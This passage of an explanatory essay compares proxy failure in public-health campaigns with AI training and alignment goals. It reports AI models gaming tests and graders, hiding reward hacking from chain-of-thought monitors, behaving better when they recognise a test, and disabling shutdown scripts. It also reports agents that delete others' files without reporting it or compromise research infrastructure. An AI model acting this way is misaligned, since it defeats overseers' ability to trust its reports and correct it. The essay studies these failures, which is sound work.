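| Causal | The people in charge change the proxy in a way that does not affect the aim | Shorter leprosy treatment lowered prevalence without reducing the number of people who fell ill |
| Adversarial | Other people, with goals of their own, exploit the proxy | Polio managers had workers mark the fingers of children who had not received the vaccine |

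The causal variant can occur without bad faith. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute it to misunderstanding or lack of foresight, and WHO had medical reasons for shortening leprosy treatment. The variants often occur together.

Regressional errors are the easiest to correct. If luck and real quality vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a drug that scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better than average, so a careful buyer can discount the score. The drug with the highest score is still the one most likely to be best. Extremal errors are more dangerous because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range with little or no warning.

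*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. Goodhart's evidence supports the first objection, because the measures central banks chose did worse than luck alone could explain.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when optimizing the proxy further is useless for the aim, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between the proxy and the aim are. When such gaps are common enough, the highest proxy scores come mainly from cases where the proxy is badly wrong.

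The leprosy campaign may have gone through both stages: deleting cured patients' names was harmless, but ending the searches left people untreated and infectious.

### The 2022 experiment

Researchers had often seen models improve and then get worse as training continued, but measuring this properly would have required an enormous number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the human judges with a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They could then optimize against a proxy and check the gold score at every step.

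They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a question and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The model itself does not change. Reinforcement learning changes the model, as described above. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, and these curves fitted it well:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

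R is the gold score, set to zero before optimization begins. The distance d measures how far the answers have moved from those the original model would have given. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard statistical measure. The constant α describes how quickly optimization raises the gold score at first, and β how strongly it lowers the score later. Each method has its own α and β. The second formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where it would make the gold score rise infinitely steeply.

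For best-of-n, d depends only on n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first formula gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred answers. The true score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and searching further makes the chosen answer worse, although its proxy score keeps rising. For reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

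Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000 and then tested its predictions for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimization could go further before backfiring. More human-style labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

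As a safeguard, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its original behaviour. In this experiment the penalty did less than expected. It had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the settings they used.

They linked α to regressional errors and β mainly to extremal ones, since simple regressional errors can slow the rise in the gold score but not reverse it. They did not expect adversarial errors, because their GPT-3-series models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They cautioned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

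The experiment also left out the difference between the labels and what people want, because it treated the gold model's scores as the truth. Human judges can be fooled. In an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as though it was grasping a ball.

Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with judgments by another model, GPT-4, used in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.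 *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiment found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. Such a law would help developers decide how much human judgment to pay for.

### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 developers were training AI agents to write and run code, often rewarding them for passing automated tests. These agents can raise their scores in more ways than by writing longer answers. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, reports reward hacking by a frontier reasoning model. It also reports that a weaker model could often detect the hacking by reading the frontier model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting.

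*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 percent more common. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate, which supports the view that the penalty caused it to stop mentioning hacking.

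If those features track the number of hacks fairly well, hacks rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end, and silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the run by what the model said would have thought cheating had fallen by more than half. The fall in India's reported leprosy cases was just as hard to interpret, but it followed a change in how officials looked for patients rather than in what the subject being measured revealed, which is what training changed in the model.

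Rates of reward hacking now vary widely between models. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a test that ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each version five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and filed no report. The table adds figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

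| Model | Developer | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A low cheating rate on a test is itself only a proxy for good behaviour outside it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs in an environment with a tempting shortcut, but in 7 percent when an added sentence said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same addition lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

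This was a few days' work, and peralice chose the sentence because it had looked especially revealing in earlier tests, so the size of the effect may be exaggerated. But the choice of test clearly matters. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's test, but on peralice's benchmark they cheated about 10 and 30 percent of the time, respectively. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly doubts that Astra is well behaved, and thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

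Reward hacking in training may also lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* summarizes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to hack coding tasks went on to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious people. When the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this in 2026 with openly available models, the models reliably learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour appeared in only some runs.

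### The parallel as an argument

The case for treating missions and AI training as examples of one process is:

1. The aim is hard to observe.
2. Somebody rewards a proxy for it.
3. The reward creates strong pressure to raise the proxy.
4. Therefore the proxy and the aim come apart.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious defence of this idea in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, applying it to bureaucracies, AI, brains and animal courtship. They call the process proxy failure. In their terms, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. In 1902, for example, French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying for rat tails. Residents cut off the tails and let the rats go, and some people bred rats for the money.

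John and colleagues' theory adds the premise that there is some way to raise the proxy without serving the aim. If officials could have paid only for a real fall in the rat population, nobody could have earned money by breeding rats. The theory also weakens the argument's conclusion. It holds that the proxy comes under pressure to diverge from the aim, but that other forces may hold this pressure back.

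The first premise holds for some missions and some training runs. A chess program can learn from whether it won, because winning is its aim, while a reward model can only estimate whether an answer helped. Polio officials can count paralysed children, but nobody can see leprosy infections as they happen. Sometimes the aim is unclear as well as hard to observe. *Building less-flawed metrics* lists confusion about the goal as a separate cause of failure, and von Eschenbach's pledge to end suffering from cancer is an example. A company that wants a "helpful" model may have the same problem when users want different things.

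The second premise fits training better than missions. In reinforcement learning, the score determines every adjustment to the AI model, whereas mission staff also respond to salaries, professional pride and concern for patients. John and colleagues treat such motives as constraints on proxy optimization. A funder can rely on these motives and pay a flat fee, which is the best contract in Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest model, but an AI model would learn nothing if every answer earned the same reward.

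Pressure is also easier to measure in training. Gao and colleagues could plot the damage against d. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a way to calculate which training pressures make a trait more common. Nobody has a comparable scale for missions. The FDA studies compare approvals before and after a deadline, but they cannot measure how much pressure a reviewer felt.

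John and colleagues suggest that more complex systems offer more ways to raise a proxy without helping the aim, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested this rigorously. In Gray Swan's results, some of the most capable AI models had the lowest rates of hacking, even though more capable models might be expected to find more of these ways. The developers may have closed off or penalized many of the hacks, or the models may have detected that they were being tested.

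John and colleagues expect proxy failure to last longest where regulators face little pressure, as in some human institutions. WHO's leprosy campaign fits this, because no outside body had to certify its success. An AI developer does face pressure, since it has competitors and can lose customers if its model games their tasks. But customers are poor judges of hacks they cannot see. One commentator on the theory also objected that selection can only remove bad proxies, and somebody still has to invent a better one.

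Other commentators doubted that the same terms could describe such different systems. Words such as "goal" and "agent" suggest intentions, which peacock tails and training programs do not have. John and colleagues use them for brevity and argue that the mechanism works without intentions. The 2022 experiment supports this argument, since best-of-n selection only picks the highest-scoring answer from a list and still makes the answers worse. The parallel therefore holds well for proxies that are optimized too hard, but it explains much less about how people redefine success.

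### Who can change the criterion

Mission leaders usually know the aim and, like WHO's leprosy staff, can help write the rules for judging success. A training process responds only to scores, not to the aim behind them, and the developer normally fixes the reward in advance, so the process can exploit a gap in that reward but cannot set a new one.

Ordinary reward hacking therefore resembles what people do when someone else sets the criterion, as with the false finger marks in Pakistan or the exam exemptions in Texas. The closest AI counterpart to quiet redefinition is reward tampering, in which a system alters its own reward signal or the process that produces it. Redefinition and tampering both make success easier to record by changing the test. Developers can make tampering harder by keeping the scoring out of the system's reach, much as outside certification keeps the people running the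 polio campaign from changing its criterion.

Even this comparison is incomplete. A redefinition is quiet because the public still believes in the old promise, whereas a model that changes its score has usually promised nothing to anyone. The people who choose the model's reward are more like mission leaders. An AI company can also decide what counts as success and report the result. Alignment researchers can do the same when they choose the tasks they will use to measure progress.

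John and colleagues point out that a regulator in one system can be an agent in another. WHO's leprosy unit set rules for national programmes, but it also had to show results to the World Health Assembly and its donors. Quietly redefining success is most tempting for people in this middle position, who answer for a target and also control how it is measured. A model in training is usually only an agent.

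The difference in knowledge is shrinking, because although the training process has no information about the aim, the model it produces may be able to describe both what the user wants and how the answer will be graded. OpenAI has found that models increasingly reason about feedback and oversight outside their assigned task, which it calls metagaming. Such reasoning is not harmful in itself, but a model cannot deliberately evade a monitor without it. A commentator on proxy failure made the related point that when regulators and agents in an organization can anticipate each other, the outcome depends on which is more sophisticated.

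AI models might also undergo goal displacement in Merton's sense, where officials come to value a rule for its own sake. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, presents evidence that current models mostly seek reward and the grader's approval, not some hidden long-term goal. Seeking reward and approval in this way would be close to Merton's "terminal value". But Schoen cautions that a model with a real long-term goal could behave identically in a test. With officials, one can at least check whether they kept following the rule after the reward for it disappeared.

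### Whether training has a deadline

When a mission is running late, its deadline gives the leaders a new reason to offer a substitute for the original goal. A training run also ends, often when the developer has used up its computing budget. But in ordinary reinforcement learning, the score for an answer does not depend on how soon the run will finish, so the approaching end does not raise the score for hacking.

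Extending a mission may give its staff time to do the work properly, but extending a training run against the same flawed proxy makes the answers worse. In the 2022 experiment, the harm came from optimizing for too long, and stopping early prevented it. More time can help if the developer uses it to collect new human judgments and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of optimization into k rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and it must fail if the rounds become too short. A mission could do something similar by regularly checking its proxy against its aim. For example, the lead programme could survey children's blood every year and then decide whether to keep replacing pipes.

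Deadlines affect the people around a training run more directly. A company with a release date has less time to design a reward and check the model's work for hacks. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* observes that people have to create proxies in limited time, so a proxy cannot include outcomes that will appear only later. Like surrogate endpoints in cancer trials, a reward based on whether a user likes an answer today leaves out later outcomes, such as whether the advice still looks good in a year.

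The closest equivalent to a deadline for the model itself is a limit on the time or number of steps it may use for one task. An agent that is running out of steps may have little chance of completing the task honestly but still be able to hack the test. Researchers could give the same agents the same tasks under different limits, tell some of them how many steps remain, and compare how often they hack. If hacking became more common near the limit only among agents that were told how many steps remained, this would resemble a mission nearing its deadline much more closely than anything in the over-optimization curves does.

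## Dated goals in AI alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems too capable for people to check directly. Some companies that build these systems have set dated goals for alignment, or for AI they hope will help with it. As with WHO's leprosy campaign, no outside body has to certify the results.

### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team's goal as "to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which put the deadline in July 2027. Superintelligence meant AI much smarter than humans. The company also promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute is the processing power used to train and run models).

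The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of compute to do the remaining work. According to a footnote, solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community with evidence and arguments. People outside OpenAI would therefore partly judge whether the team had succeeded, but the footnote did not specify who would speak for the community or how many of its members had to agree.

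OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and moved its remaining staff to other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, it never received the promised compute and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

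It was hard to tell whether OpenAI was keeping its compute promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. If the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, the team would get 80 units in total under the first reading and 20 under the second. Under the third, OpenAI could have given the team a tiny share in the first ten months without breaking the promise. Once OpenAI dissolved the team, it could no longer argue that the rest would come later, at least for the team's own share.

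OpenAI abandoned its goal, much as the National Cancer Institute went silent about its goal for 2000. It never said that it had solved the problem, and it did not replace its test with an easier one. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, responded to Leike by describing an approach that relied more on testing the models then in development.

The original deadline is still seven months away, but there is little prospect of meeting it. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

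### The automated research intern

OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher after the team ended. In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI (2025) set new dates of September 2026 for an AI research "intern" and March 2028 for a full AI researcher. Altman warned viewers that the company had "set goals and missed them miserably before".

These are capability goals, since they concern what AI can do rather than whether it does what people intend. OpenAI links them to alignment by arguing that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety. The 2023 plan also relied on an automated researcher, but specified that it would work on alignment. Kahn calls the newer reasoning circular because OpenAI would be addressing the dangers of powerful AI by building more powerful AI.

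On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". By then it had described the intern in several ways.

| When | What the intern would do | How independently |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Meaningfully accelerate our researchers" using a large amount of compute | Pachocki used "autonomously" only of the 2028 system |
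| March 2026 | Take on tasks that would take a person a few days | "An autonomous AI research intern" |
| April 2026 | Work on specific technical ideas | "Mostly autonomously", but for shorter periods than the full researcher |
| September 2026 | Carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | "Under human direction" |

The March wording comes from Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* also called the intern autonomous. By September, the wording had dropped "autonomous" and added human direction. An early report, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, set an even higher bar. It paraphrases Pachocki as saying that the intern should handle "end-to-end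 work packages" and reliably propose follow-on experiments, though the paraphrase may be loose.

There is a reasonable case that the meaning stayed the same. Human interns also work under direction, and Pachocki told Heaven in the same interview that people would still be in charge and set the goals. The phrase "by itself" was Heaven's own. In April, on the Unsupervised Learning podcast episode *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), Pachocki said the intern and the researcher differed in how long the system could work mostly on its own and how specific its instructions had to be. He did not expect a system that year that could simply be told to solve alignment.

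This defence is more convincing about the size of the task than about the degree of independence. A manager can direct an intern by setting a task on Monday and reading the results on Thursday, or by stepping in every hour. The March wording suggests the first, and the September wording is consistent with either.

The first and last rows of the table also differ in whether they define success as an effect or an ability, which has little to do with autonomy. In October 2025 the intern was supposed to speed up OpenAI's researchers. The September definition describes an ability that a system could have without making research any faster. OpenAI does believe that its tools are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it presents this as an impression shared by many of its staff and consistent with the data.

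### Effort and results

By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organization. Kahn reported this as more than three days of "research output", but OpenAI called it "effort". The figure measures how long agents run, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. Experiments per researcher had also reached a record, though OpenAI noted that its compute had grown as well. The company acknowledged that such figures are easy to gather but hard to interpret.

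Success rates are a closer measure of the criterion. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success generally rose between January and July. However, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The definition of the intern also covers longer tasks, of up to a few days.

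In November the company released newer figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

None of this contradicts the September announcement, since "under human direction" allows any number of interventions. The definition also has no minimum success rate, so an agent that finished only one such task in ten would arguably satisfy it.

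Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published its own grade. The complaint is fair because outsiders cannot check the data. But Gear Live's best evidence against OpenAI's claim, the rate of intervention, came from OpenAI's own announcement. A company trying to hide a lowered standard would probably have left it out. The episode looks more like von Eschenbach's pledge, which was too vague to fail, than like the leprosy campaign's changes to how cases were counted.

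The 2028 goal has the same weakness. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying that the company wanted to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means". Pachocki called the system "fully automated" in October 2025, whereas the September announcement describes a researcher that "can work under human supervision". The added supervision may be a safety measure unrelated to the system's ability. If so, OpenAI could make that clear now by publishing how often the system must succeed without help.

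### Two goals at Anthropic

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. Developers can read every number in a model but often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

The deadline is either less than four weeks or more than a year away, depending on how one reads "by 2027". It is harder to judge whether researchers can find "most" problems, because nobody knows how many a model has. One way around this is to plant the faults. In an Anthropic exercise that Amodei describes, one team gave a model a fault and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. If researchers plant ten faults and find eight, they have found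 most of them. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers pointed out that in one exercise of this kind the searchers had the training documents, a few of which were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

In the same essay, Amodei bet that interpretability would become a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). He described a scan with a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, which sounds almost the same as the goal for 2027. He may have meant something more modest for 2027, or he may have set his staff a target several years ahead of his own forecast. If Anthropic misses the 2027 goal, that would be a failure under the first reading but roughly what he expected under the second.

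The clearest progress so far came in 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The rate of bad behaviour in its alignment tests had fallen to zero. Researchers found that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. They identified the pattern of internal activity that went with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, a technique called steering, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. Steering might have caused some of the bad behaviour if the pattern also contained concepts related to misbehaving, though the DeepMind researchers doubt that it did. Either way, researchers had used interpretability to find one problem that ordinary tests had missed.

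Amodei set another goal in a January 2026 essay. *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, a page of excerpts with comments, quotes him calling it "a feasible goal for 2026" to train Claude so that it "almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution". *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's written account of the values it wants Claude to have, relies mostly on "holistic judgments" instead of fixed rules, so deciding whether Claude has gone against its spirit also takes judgement.

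The meaning of "almost never" depends on which situations one counts. Suppose Claude violates the constitution in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, and in one of every three that offer a tempting chance to cheat. If one conversation in 1,000 offers such a chance, the overall rate is about 4 in 10,000. Anthropic could then truthfully say that Claude almost never misbehaves, even though a critic could point out that it gives in to temptation a third of the time.

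The invented rate of one in three is close to the rate peralice measured for Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut, though Gray Swan measured a much lower rate across a wider set of scenarios. Both tests were designed to elicit cheating, so they do not show how Claude behaves with most users. But with the year nearly over, they make it hard to claim that Claude almost never cheats when given the chance.

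### The promise to pause

Some commitments depend on a condition instead of a date. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing the development of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

Anthropic's reason was that stopping alone would achieve little while others carried on. Amodei had made the general argument a month earlier in the January essay, where he wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He expected commercial competition to make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on the risks, and saw legislation as the only solution.

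Critics were not persuaded, and in November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organizers cited the February decision. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all want a pause.

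The critics have a good point about timing. A promise to pause is easy for a company to keep when it has no close rivals, and Anthropic dropped its promise as competition made it harder to keep. But a pause could leave the public worse off if it let a less careful company take the lead, and a company that has come to believe this does better to say so than to leave in place a promise it expects to break. Anthropic revised the policy openly, but the revision also made it easier to comply with.

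Events at OpenAI that summer bear on both arguments. After its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A company can therefore stop some work on its own, at least briefly. In August OpenAI placed further restrictions on a model called Astra. Over the next week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the workloads it analysed, but researchers offset about 85 percent of the drop by moving work to other models. A company could therefore keep a promise to pause work on a particular model while its research as a whole barely slowed.

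### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had no public deadline, but it changed its goal in 2025 partly because it thought time might be short. The team had hoped to work out how neural networks' internal calculations produce all of their behaviour. It announced that it was giving this up for more limited work to help prepare for artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities.

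Under the new method, researchers first choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would matter for safety, such as catching a model that is secretly working against its users. They then pick a proxy task that they can attempt on today's models and that gives a clear result. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would make them believe they were closer to the North Star. For example, people may one day need to understand an AI whose answers are too advanced for them to judge. Researchers can imitate this by trying to interpret a current model while letting only a weaker model see its answers.

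The team's own experience was one reason for the change. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal activity into concepts that people can recognize. It judged these tools mainly by how accurately a few concepts at a time could reconstruct the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the remaining error had to be for the tools to be useful. The tools often did poorly on practical tasks. For instance, the researchers had expected detectors built from these concepts to cope better with unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. The tools were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

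Reconstruction error was already a proxy, and the team had worked on it for months without checking it against anything that mattered. Turning to proxy tasks brought the work closer to its aim in this case, even though it sounds like a retreat.

Models had also begun to show behaviour that researchers could previously only theorize about, such as recognizing when they were being tested, so there was more to study directly. Complete reverse-engineering still looked very distant, but the team did not rule it out and thought some researchers should continue to pursue it.

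To guard against drift, the team advises researchers to ask regularly how a proxy could fail to track the North Star, and to replace it if it does. Its example is a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes that it should lie. Such a detector would score very well on a test full of these admissions but miss a model that deceives more carefully. The team also advises researchers to try simple methods first, to limit open-ended exploration to a set period, often two weeks, with at most one extension, and ideally to review the results with somebody outside the project.

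One of the rules is looser and lets researchers who are exploring choose the proxy task after they have their findings. This suits early work, when nobody knows what they will find. But with enough tasks to choose from, almost any finding will do well on one of them, which is the same risk as choosing a drug trial's main outcome after seeing the data.

In a small investigation using this approach, researchers studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions, although its behaviour had looked like resistance to human control. Once they told it that shutting down took priority over everything else, it always complied. They did not need access to the model's internal workings. The investigation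 settled the question only for Gemini, since another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

One objection is that the method favours quick results over breakthroughs, since Newton could not have named a proxy task for mechanics. The team accepts that this may be right, and its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. They think more than enough researchers in their field already follow their curiosity. An Anthropic group whose work they admire uses proxy tasks mainly as a final check and otherwise studies whatever looks interesting.

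One critic argued more broadly that much of the safety field has settled for small reductions in risk, and that newcomers may never learn that anybody hoped for a real solution. The critic considered the DeepMind team more principled than most. Another researcher replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that nothing is likely to "solve" alignment outright. They disagree about whether partial understanding is enough. If simple tools can detect a dangerous model's intentions, the new approach is sensible. If detecting them requires a nearly complete understanding of the model, researchers could keep improving on proxy tasks without making anyone safer.

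A long-time sceptic of this kind of interpretability thanked the team for announcing the change and said that most people who change direction do so quietly.

### Easy problems and hard ones

Automation could lead researchers to favor measurable problems even more. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, published by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues in August 2026, describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

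The qualifier "well-characterized" in the title is important because somebody had already defined each failure and built a way to measure it, so the agents could try an idea, see the score and try another. Much alignment research consists of deciding which failures to worry about in the first place.

AI has been much less impressive at judging research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposed safety projects and asked them to choose one from each pair. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for humans. That score may overstate the model's ability. If each pair counts once, it got about 55 right, and somebody tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 25. Picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models,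 two scored near chance and one scored below it.

The experts' labels are also an imperfect guide to good research, as the 77 percent figure suggests. But the contrast between the two studies is what the multitask model predicts. Agents have made measured work much easier, and a laboratory that wants visible progress can now produce a great deal of it.

This need not leave the harder problems neglected. Laboratories could divide the work as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest, with agents taking the measured tasks and people spending more time on the unmeasured ones. OpenAI's August figures hint at this division, since high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced, but that may only mean that agents are bad at planning. It would be useful to know how much time human alignment researchers spend on problems without a score, and whether it has risen since agents took over some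 of the scored ones.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues examined whether tests of AI safety measured anything apart from general ability. They combined many models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely each safety test followed it. Many did so closely, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. A better-informed model will score higher on it without being more honest. Developers could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which is what the paper's title means.

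A safety test whose scores correlate closely with general capability can still have some value, since a model that knows more medicine may really give less dangerous advice. But that improvement would have come without any safety research, so it is weak evidence that the research is working.

Ren and other researchers followed this up in 2025 with *The MASK Benchmark*, which separates honesty from knowledge. They asked a model neutral questions to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. A model that contradicted its belief counted as lying, whether or not the belief was true. Larger models held more accurate beliefs but were no more honest.

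## Telling an honest revision from a quiet one

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its goal partly because its own research had given it reason to doubt the old one. This is normal in research, since people usually know less when they set a target than they do a few years later. Keeping a bad target can also do harm.

Lockwood and colleagues wanted WHO to redefine the leprosy campaign. They point out that its planners never considered that finding and treating more patients might not reduce the spread of the disease in some countries. They say a target, like a battle strategy, needs regular review. Between 2007 and 2010, Brazil's government tried to persuade WHO to revise the target, but it readopted the target in 2011 after a change of leadership in its health surveillance service.

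Bad targets may be common. Lockwood and colleagues would set an elimination target only for a disease that is easy to diagnose, treatable and not very infectious, and only if doctors can tell a current infection from a past one. Of the diseases that WHO listed for elimination by 2015 or 2020, they thought only rabies in Latin America qualified.

### Five questions about a change

Since honest programmes also change their targets, an outsider has to look at how and why the change happened. Five questions help:

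- Does the change make success easier?
- Did the programme announce it before anyone knew the result?
- Does the programme still report the old measure?
- Would its reasons hold if it were not about to miss the target?
- Who approved the change?

The other four answers matter much more when a change makes success easier to achieve, though such a change may still be right. A change that makes success harder needs little further checking.

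A revision is more credible if it is announced before the result is known, because anyone who already knows the result can pick a criterion that it meets. But an early announcement is weak evidence of honesty if managers can already see where the figures are heading.

Reporting the old measure alongside the new one usually takes few resources, and it lets readers judge the change for themselves. If the old measure takes too many resources to maintain, the programme can report both for a year or two so that readers can see how far they differ.

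One way to test the reasons for a revision is to ask whether a programme comfortably ahead of schedule would still have made it. The officials who added animal infections to the criterion for Guinea worm would still have had to do so, since infected dogs could start new human outbreaks. A leprosy programme well ahead of its target would probably not have decided to stop examining patients' families.

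Approval for a revision should come from somebody who does not benefit when the programme succeeds. Such independence is a matter of degree, since an outside body may have helped to set the target or may depend on the programme for its information.

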